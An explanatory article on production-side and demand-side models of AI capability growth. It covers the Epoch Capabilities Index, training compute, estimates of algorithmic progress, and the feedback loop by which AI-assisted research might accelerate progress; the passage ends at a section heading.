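# Demand-side and production-side models of AI capability growth

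## What the two kinds of model explain

Models of AI capability growth are used to answer questions such as "how capable will AI be in three years?" by working out what makes AI systems improve. They fall roughly into two kinds. A production-side model starts from the inputs to building an AI system, above all computing power and research, and computes the resulting capability. A demand-side model starts from what users will pay for AI and derives how much developers invest, and so how capable their systems become.

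To answer the three-year question, a production-side modeller would start with trends in the inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though it adds that data since 2024 are scarce. If that growth continues at fourfold, and better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for any given result to a third each year, a developer's effective computing power will be 12 times as great after one year and 1,728 times as great after three. The modeller then needs a rule for converting that multiple into a capability score, but does not need to know who pays for the chips.

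A demand-side model starts with what users will pay. Suppose users now spend $50 billion a year on AI and would spend $100 billion on noticeably better systems. Developers invest if the extra $50 billion justifies the cost of building those systems. They buy chips and train a better system, and its quality determines what users will pay the following year. Repeating this cycle three times produces a capability forecast. If users value the improvement at only $10 billion, investment slows and so does capability growth, even though chips and algorithms haven't changed.

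### Capability and its measures

Capability, written C, means what AI systems can do, as measured by some index. One of the two indices in common use, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025.

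The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Cunningham and colleagues describe both as common but flawed measures; their own calculations use the ECI. A deeper problem is that any single number hides differences between kinds of ability. They distinguish "narrow" capability, useful for improving AI algorithms, from "broad" capability, useful for producing things of economic value, and allow for narrow capability to advance faster. This matters for comparing the two kinds of model because a production-side calculation usually ends in a benchmark score, while users pay for whatever helps them, and scores and usefulness need not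 rise together.

### Compute and algorithms

Training compute (T) is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that a developer uses to train a model. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI, estimates that one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year. A thousand of them running for a year with no idle time would supply about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

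Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, for customers or for research. If one answer takes 10¹⁴ operations, a billion answers take 10²³ and two billion take twice that. Training is a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once and can then copy the model freely, while inference is a recurring cost that the developer pays at every use.

Developers can also trade training compute against inference compute. A model that works longer on a problem, or tries several solutions and picks the best, can match a larger model that answers at once. In one example in *GATE*, using up to 100 times as much inference compute on a task makes a training run of 10³⁰ operations equivalent to one of 10³¹. But a model can't do a task far beyond its trained ability, however long it runs.

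Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a result that took 900 units of compute last year takes 300 this year, A has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues use the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as the fixed level. The training compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure.

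Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T. If training compute doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute rises sixfold. The definition treats the two as interchangeable, which is convenient but may be wrong, because some algorithms help only at large scale.

### Growth rates in logarithms

Quantities that multiply every year are easier to handle as logarithms. If a quantity grows by a factor F over one year, its logarithmic growth rate is ln F, where ln is the natural logarithm. Tripling in a year is a growth rate of ln 3, about 1.10. Fourfold growth is ln 4, about 1.39. (An ordinary percentage would put tripling at 200%, so the two conventions diverge badly at the speeds common in AI.)

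The point of the conversion is that the logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

ln(A × T) = ln A + ln T

In the production-side example above, algorithmic efficiency grows at 1.10 a year and training compute at 1.39, so effective compute grows at their sum, 2.49. Over three years this adds up to about 7.46, and raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives the same factor of 1,728.

Logarithms also let us compare estimates stated in different forms. The 700-fold gain over seven years is a growth rate of ln 700 ÷ 7, or 0.94 a year. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 9 to 16 months, which is a rate of 0.52 to 0.92 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 (0.69) divided by the growth rate, so a quantity that triples every year, a rate of ln 3 (1.10), doubles about every seven and a half months.

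### Elasticity and equilibrium

The elasticity of Y with respect to X is the percentage change in Y caused by a 1% change in X, with everything else unchanged. If a 1% price cut leads users to buy 2% more, the elasticity of purchases to price is −2. Elasticity equals the change in ln Y divided by the change in ln X, so for a power function Y = Xᵃ it is the exponent a.

A percentage change in the ECI means little because the ECI is a score in points, so it must be converted before an elasticity can be used. Cunningham and colleagues define capability, C, as the exponential of the ECI, so that ln C is the ECI score. From Epoch's data, they take the elasticity of C with respect to training compute to be about 6.5. A 1% rise in compute therefore raises C by about 6.5%, and tripling compute adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 ECI points. The size of this elasticity depends on the choice of scale. One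 ECI point multiplies C by 2.72, so the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 become a factor of almost nine million, which does not mean that Opus 4.8 is nine million times as useful.

An equilibrium is a state in which supply equals demand at the current price and no buyer or developer gains by changing its own choice. Suppose 100 million people want an AI subscription at $20 a month and developers can serve exactly 100 million. At $15, if 130 million wanted one, 30 million would go without, and a developer could raise its price and still sell everything it had. Likewise, a developer keeps buying compute until the last dollar spent brings in only a dollar of extra revenue, counted in today's money.

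### Sorting a model by what it takes as given

Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller supplies it as an input and endogenous if the model determines it. A model is production-side if the growth of compute is exogenous, and demand-side if the modeller derives that growth from what buyers will pay.

| Quantity | Production-side model | Demand-side model |
|---|---|---|
| What users would pay for a given capability | Absent | Exogenous |
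| Investment and the growth of compute | Exogenous | Endogenous |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Either | Either |
| Rule linking effective compute to capability | Exogenous | Exogenous |
| Capability | Endogenous | Endogenous |

Knowing that users will pay for a better model isn't enough to work out how much compute the model requires. A demand-side forecast therefore still needs the production side's technical rule for estimating compute, and any error in that rule affects both the demand-side and production-side forecasts.

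A model that takes spending or compute as given is production-side, even if it includes money or a feedback loop. For example, a forecaster might assume that developers spend $100 billion on chips next year and $200 billion the year after, then convert dollars into operations at current chip prices. That model is production-side because the spending path is assumed. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI systems help to improve algorithms, a feedback loop that makes algorithmic efficiency endogenous, but the model is still production-side because it takes training compute as given.

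Later in the same paper, capability raises economic output, which can mean the revenue of a single AI firm, and that output pays for more compute. The growth of compute is now determined inside the model, and this moves the model towards the demand side. But it represents users only through one elasticity, of output to capability, for which the paper reports little direct evidence. *GATE* also determines investment inside the model, through an imagined planner who maximises households' consumption, without a market of buyers and sellers.

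"Production-side" and "demand-side" are not standard terms. Economists would more often say that a model has exogenous or endogenous investment. When a model combines both sides, asking which quantities the modeller assumed is more useful than asking which label fits best.

### Capability is not the same as economic effect

Many published forecasts about AI and the economy belong to neither kind, because they estimate AI's effect on gross domestic product (GDP) or productivity without forecasting capability. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth per year. The highest comes from *GATE*, which also models capability growth.

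Two of the best known come from the economist Daron Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*. Both use the same formula for the ten-year gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is profitable × average labour-cost saving × labour's share of value added

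Acemoglu's figures are roughly 0.20, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.57, which multiply to about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's central figures are 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.57, which multiply to 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

The formula has no term for improvement in AI systems. Cunningham objected in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (October 2025) that both forecasts "effectively assume that AI will not get any better". This is a fair description of how both use the formula, although Aghion and Bunel do let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable from 23% to about 50%. In their forecast, AI gets cheaper over the decade but doesn't learn to do anything new. The falling cost explains only about a third of the nearly tenfold gap between the two results, measured in logarithms.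 Almost half comes from the share of tasks counted as exposed, because Aghion and Bunel rely on a different study of which work AI can affect.

In some growth models, capability rises at a rate the modeller chooses. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work is in Cunningham's collection, assume full automation after 20 years in one scenario and after five in another, then calculate the effects on output and wages. Their model forecasts the economic effects of each capability path but gives no reason to expect one path over the other.

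*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that separated the two questions. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by 2030, then forecast the US economy under each. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, which is close to a 50% time horizon of one day for that kind of work. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, lists 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with a strong record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

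The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%. Yet even under the rapid scenario, the economists' forecast for annual GDP growth was 3.5%, compared with a median of 2.5% when no scenario was specified. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. They contrast this with the view, which they attribute to Cunningham, that the dispute is mainly about the pace of progress. The result describes what experts believed, and they could all be wrong about the pace. Still, it suggests that two people could agree on an ECI score for 2029 and disagree widely about GDP.

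A demand-side modeller, unlike a production-side one, has to address the argument over AI's economic effects, because the capability forecast depends on one of those effects, the revenue that better systems earn. But the modeller only needs to estimate AI firms' revenue, not AI's effect on GDP. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an AI firm whose revenue grows can afford more chips and data whether or not AI has made much difference to the wider economy.

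## Modelling capability from compute and algorithms

The basic production-side model adds two growth rates and multiplies the sum by a slope:

ECI in t years = ECI today + s × (g_T + g_A) × t

Here g_T and g_A are the logarithmic growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and s is the number of ECI points gained per unit of log effective compute. A modeller has to choose an index, estimate s and project both growth rates. The arithmetic is easy, but researchers usually estimate s and g_A from the same data, so a mistake in one causes a mistake in the other.

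### Choosing a capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical method behind the ECI. They give every AI model a capability value and every benchmark a difficulty value on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a steepness, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

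score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness is 3 and the model's capability is half a unit above the difficulty, it scores σ(1.5), or 82%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some models were tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a newer, hard one. These overlaps let the fit place models from different years on one scale, even if those models had no benchmark in common. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so any relation later found between capability and compute was not built into it.

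The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI rescales the fitted values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, the same models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Describing each model with a single number loses some information, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values still explain about 81% of the variation. Claude models, for example, do better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images.

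### From effective compute to ECI points

Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute and found a roughly straight line. If the line is straight, s is constant, and each doubling of compute adds the same number of capability points whether a developer starts from a small model or a large one.

Cunningham and colleagues take their value of 6.5 for s from a regression of ECI scores on log training compute across the models in Epoch's data. At that slope, doubling compute adds 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds 15. The regression only covers training compute, so they rely on A and T being interchangeable in effective compute to apply the same slope to algorithms.

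For training compute, the simplest projection continues the past trend of four- to fivefold growth a year, with 4.5 as the middle value.

### From research effort to algorithmic efficiency

A modeller could extrapolate algorithmic efficiency in the same way. But better algorithms come from people doing research, and a plain extrapolation can't tell us what would happen if developers hired more slowly. Economists link the two with an idea production function that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

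Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the rate at which A increases, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The two exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for some researchers duplicating work or spending their time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 41%. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

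The exponent β is above 0 and describes ideas getting harder to find, which Ord calls fishing out. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

g_A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and A has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before. With a fixed number of researchers, growth keeps slowing, so steady growth in A requires a steadily growing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

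On a steady path, g_A is constant, so the two forces acting on it must cancel. More researchers push g_A up at the rate λ × g_L, where g_L is the growth rate of L, while harder ideas pull it down at the rate β × g_A. Setting these equal gives

g_A / g_L = λ / β

This ratio is the return to research, or the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. It can be estimated from two observed growth rates, without measuring λ or β separately.

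But past growth rates are enough to forecast A only while research effort keeps growing at a steady rate. Suppose A and research effort both triple every year, so the return is 1, and research effort then stops growing. The past growth rates and the return are the same whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5, but the slowdown differs. After three years, growth in A falls from threefold a year to about 1.3-fold if both are 1, and to about 1.5-fold if both are 0.5.

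Research also requires compute, so Cunningham and colleagues replace L with a broader research effort, R, that combines staff, compute for experiments, and inference compute for AI systems that assist the research. They calculate R's growth rate by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. This is because a developer who minimises costs will spend more on inputs that contribute more, so with constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If developers spent equally on staff growing 2.5-fold a year and compute growing 3.3-fold, the log growth rate of research effort would be 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 1.19 = 1.06, or 2.9-fold growth a year.

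The actual shares are unknown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Based on these estimates, they assume that research effort triples each year. They also assume that A triples each year, so the return to research is 1. If A instead grew tenfold a year, the figure some researchers now favour, the return would be 2.1.

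Only about 10% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went largely to experiments, which count as research effort here. A shortage of chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in training compute, so a forecaster who lowers g_T should probably lower g_A too.

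### Adding up the growth rates

With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, g_T is 1.50. With algorithmic efficiency tripling, g_A is 1.10. At 6.5 points per unit, the formula gives

6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10) ≈ 17 ECI points a year

Compute contributes about 10 of these points and algorithms about 7. By the rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling, time horizons would double every three and a half months.

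The best ECI score has risen a little more slowly than the formula's 17 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As of December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard listed 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The formula's figure is near the top of that interval.

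The fit is worse for earlier years. Ho and colleagues found that growth in the best scores sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year, or from about 8 to about 16 ECI points. The date and size of this break are uncertain, because their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Among models without reasoning, Epoch's trend is only 6 points a year. But the training-compute trend in the formula goes back to 2010, so with constant rates the formula also gives 17 points a year for 2023, about twice the actual rate.

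Ho and colleagues think reasoning models probably caused the faster pace. A modeller can account for them by raising g_A from 2024 onwards, but only with hindsight, because the formula gives no way to predict the change.

### Whether the slope already includes algorithmic progress

Newer models usually have both more training compute and better algorithms, so the slope of 6.5, estimated by regressing on compute alone, includes some of the algorithmic gains. Multiplying g_A by the same slope then counts part of algorithmic progress twice.

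Suppose the true slope is 5, and a model released a year after another has 4.5 times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient. The newer model scores 5 × 2.60, or 13 points higher. A line through these two models has a slope of 8.7, because all 13 points are divided by the 1.50 units of extra log compute. Including large and small models from the same year would bring the estimate closer to 5, but still above it. A regression slope of 6.5 is about what we should expect if the true slope is somewhat lower.

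Ho and colleagues checked for this bias in their own data. The slope was 0.22 in their units across all models with compute estimates. It averaged 0.168 within three families of Meta's Llama models, where members of a family share algorithms and data but differ in size. If the 6.5 has the same proportional bias, the corrected value is 6.5 × 0.168 / 0.22, or about 5.0.

With a slope of 5, the example gives 13 points a year instead of 17, so the double counting adds about 4 points a year. The lower figure is slightly below Epoch's 14.

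The correction is rough, and the slope varies between model families. Llama 2-70B has ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as Llama 2-7B and was trained with the same recipe, so it took about ten times the compute. In Epoch AI's table it scores 15.2 points higher, a slope of 6.6. Llama 3.1-405B is about 50 times the size of Llama 3.1-8B but scores only 13.6 points higher, a slope of 3.5. These slopes are also imprecise, because the 90% intervals for the two small models are each 16 or 17 points wide. The direction of the bias is clear, but the estimate of its size is based on twelve models from one company, none of them a reasoning model.

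### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The idea of measuring algorithmic progress by the compute it saves comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, as a fixed target. By 2019, developers could reach it with 44 times less compute, which means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

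*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can change by around a factor of ten depending on whether the performance target is easy or hard. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. If old methods can't reach the target at any realistic scale, algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

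For language models, the usual starting point is a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho. It covers 2012 to 2023 and finds a threefold gain each year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The 17-point example uses this figure. The estimate predates reasoning models and excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

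The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses the Llama families to estimate the slope of capability against log training compute, which is 0.168. They use this slope to subtract the part of each model's capability that its training compute explains. The remainder is their measure of algorithmic quality, so it includes anything else that raises benchmark scores. Among the most capable models, it rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by the slope converts this into a change in log compute of 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of six each year.

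These figures are consistent. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. Dividing that by 0.168 gives 1.5 units of log compute, or 4.5-fold growth a year, which matches the example.

The sixfold estimate is still fragile, because it comes from dividing by a small, uncertain number and then exponentiating. With the slope from Llama 2 (0.20) it becomes fourfold, and with the slope from Llama 3.1 (0.12) it becomes twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tried several other methods on their data:

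| Method used by Ho and colleagues | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Slope from Llama families, models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Slope from all models, models with the best algorithms | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
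| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The single regression has difficulty separating the effects of compute and algorithms because the two improved together. Direct comparison avoids estimating a slope but depends on a few pairs of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a gain of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold.

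Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. Cunningham and colleagues list a 3.5-fold estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and a tenfold estimate from Ho's February 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Both cover post-training as well as pretraining.

The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The paper estimates the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. It picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fits a line through those models.

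MIRI calls this catch-up progress. It is the speed at which developers become able to reproduce an existing capability with little compute, which differs from the quantity in the formula. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can, for example, train a small model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and the small model's compute total doesn't include the compute that went into the stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. With MIRI's figures and the 6.5 slope, the formula predicts that the frontier should be rising by 28 to 36 points a year, at least twice the observed pace.

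Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, lists three that look alike: a halving of required compute about every 8 months from Epoch AI, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from a study of AI prices. But the price study starts from what users pay for open models and adjusts for cheaper hardware, so it mostly concerns the cost of running a model, which could fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

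A forecaster should therefore take s and g_A from the same method. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a slope of 5 requires algorithms to improve 3.7-fold a year to produce the observed 14 points a year, while a slope of 6.5 requires only 1.9-fold. Combining the slope of 6.5 with a tenfold algorithmic gain would give 25 points a year, which no version of the ECI trend supports.

### When gains depend on scale

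So far, A has been a single number that applies to every training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this doesn't hold. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the key innovations of that period to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, these innovations gave less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. The total gain at small scale is therefore less than 100-fold, and the earlier estimate is more than 200 times larger.

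Further experiments at different sizes explained much of the gap. Some innovations save little compute in small runs, but the savings grow with the size of the run. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes the work, attributes most of the past decade's pretraining gains to these innovations.

Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. Over eleven years, the small-scale rate compounds to about 86-fold and the frontier rate to about 24,000-fold. The small-scale result and the 22,000-fold estimate can both be right if they apply to training runs of different sizes.

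This changes what A × T means. Algorithmic efficiency is now a function of training compute, and some of the growth that a modeller attributes to algorithms would not have happened without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms. Under the ordinary formula, C = A × T, C would have risen to 100,000.

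If training compute keeps growing at its past rate, scale dependence hardly affects the forecast, because the past trend in A already reflects increasingly large training runs. It matters when compute growth slows. If T stops growing, the ordinary formula still gives a gain of 6.5 × 1.10, or about 7 points a year, from algorithms alone. If algorithms improved only at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year, the gain would be 2.6 points. The right figure for a frontier developer with fixed compute is unknown and could be between the two.

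Scale dependence also undermines the assumption that A and T have the same slope. A regression on training compute estimates the effect of compute, and the effect of better algorithms could be larger or smaller. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes new algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and that they had too few frontier models of very different sizes to test this assumption.

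Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because developers were heading towards larger scale. They point out that academic laboratories, which have little compute, look for methods that make better use of small runs. If compute stopped growing, the leading developers might do the same, and progress at a fixed scale could be faster than the historical 1.5-fold.

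The historical evidence gives only limited support to this hope. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by a team at the University of Chicago, reviews past advances and reports some small experiments. The team found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But these advances came when compute was growing quickly, so they can't show what researchers would find if compute were limited for a long time.

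### Missing compute data and the residual

Estimating s and g_A requires knowing how much compute each model took to train, and outsiders often have to guess this for the models that matter most. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the Epoch team says that compute data are much more limited for closed models, which their developers keep private, and especially for recent ones. Regressions therefore rely more on older and open models.

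An error in the estimated growth of training compute causes an opposite error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. With the same slope of 5 and observed gain of 14 points a year, algorithms improved 3.7-fold if training compute grew 4.5-fold. If compute grew only 3.3-fold, in line with the supply of chips, they improved fivefold. The combined growth is the same in both cases, so a forecast that continues both trends wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a forecast of what happens when chip supply tightens would be wrong.

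Developers build reasoning models, the systems behind the faster trend since 2024, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Published scaling laws for pretraining relate compute and data to how well a model predicts text, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the equivalent laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Outsiders therefore don't know whether ten times as much reinforcement learning adds the 15 points that the 6.5 slope implies, or far less. If a growing share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning, a slope estimated from older models may not apply.

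Even with perfect compute data, A would be a residual, the part of the gain in capability that compute doesn't explain. Economists measure total factor productivity in the same way, and both measures have the same weakness: they include the effects of anything the analyst leaves out. For A, that could include better training data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, g_A depends heavily on what developers spend on data, and the number of researchers won't predict it well.

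Tuning models to do well on benchmarks would also inflate the residual, though probably not by much. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Inference compute may be a larger omission, since a reasoning model can score higher just by reasoning for longer. When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest. Any extra points from longer reasoning then count as algorithmic efficiency.

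## Adding AI's own contribution to research

The models described so far treat people and chips as the inputs to research and AI systems only as its output. But developers now use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and tune training, so a better system speeds up work on its successor. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

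Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI's contribution to research might not accelerate AI progress, because ideas get harder to find and research can run short of an input that AI doesn't supply. They trace the economic literature on the subject to a 2017 paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, an early formal model of how AI progress might accelerate.

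### The core feedback loop

In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this loop makes progress speed up even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

The condition for it follows from the idea production function in the previous section, with research effort R in place of the number of researchers:

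g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Capability C rises by s%, where s is the slope of about 6.5. Research effort then rises by u × s%, where u is the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in C. This pushes g_A up by λ × u × s%, while harder ideas pull it down by β%. Growth speeds up if the push is larger than the pull. Dividing both by β gives

(λ / β) × u × s > 1

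The first term is the return to research, the second is the response of research effort to capability, and the third is the response of capability to algorithms. If the product of the three is 1, algorithms improve at a constant rate. If it is below 1 and nothing else grows, progress slows, even if AI does all the research.

A product below 1 still matters for a forecast when staff and chips are growing. If the product is 0.5, each extra 1% of research effort from staff and chips eventually leads to another 0.5% from better AI, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow twice as fast as without AI's help.

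### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and the slope at 6.5, so u has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Because ln C is the ECI score, one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research 15% more productive.

For comparison, they take a survey of Anthropic's engineers, published with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit was close to zero, and Opus 4.8:

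ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

This is below the threshold, and the product of the three terms is about 0.56. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs compute for experiments as well as engineers' work. A separate METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. A 2x gain over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point.

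The three terms differ in how much evidence supports them. The slope comes from data, and the return to research comes from the assumed tripling of both algorithmic efficiency and research effort. For u, Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence", and the 9% is a rough check. In a research note on the paper published by METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

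The threshold is less fragile than it looks. At a slope of 6.5, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points a year and requires tripling research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort again with no new staff or chips. They would do so if each point raised research effort by 15%, but at 9% per point they would raise it only 1.9-fold.

The threshold therefore depends on how many ECI points a year come from algorithms. With a slope of 5 and the matching 3.7-fold annual gain in efficiency, the threshold is 17%. With a tenfold gain, the slope has to be about 3.7 to fit the observed 14 points a year, and the threshold is 13%. The threshold falls to 7%, below the current estimate, only with a tenfold gain and a mismatched slope of 6.5.

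### Why the response is probably rising

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest ECI points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If half of the fourfold gain, in logarithms, came with the last four points, each of those points would have raised productivity by 17%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

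They also cite figures from two companies. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with people's decisions. Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

There is a structural reason to expect a rise too. If a developer minimises its costs, then

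u = γ × inference compute's share of research spending

Here γ measures how well a more capable model replaces extra copies of a less capable one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies. If γ is 0.3, inference would have to take just over half of research spending for u to reach 0.15. If γ is 0.15, u would barely reach that level even if inference took all research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows inference's actual share, but it is probably still small, and u should rise as that share grows.

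OpenAI's 100-fold increase also complicates the calibration, because more inference compute means more research effort. Effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

### Compute for experiments

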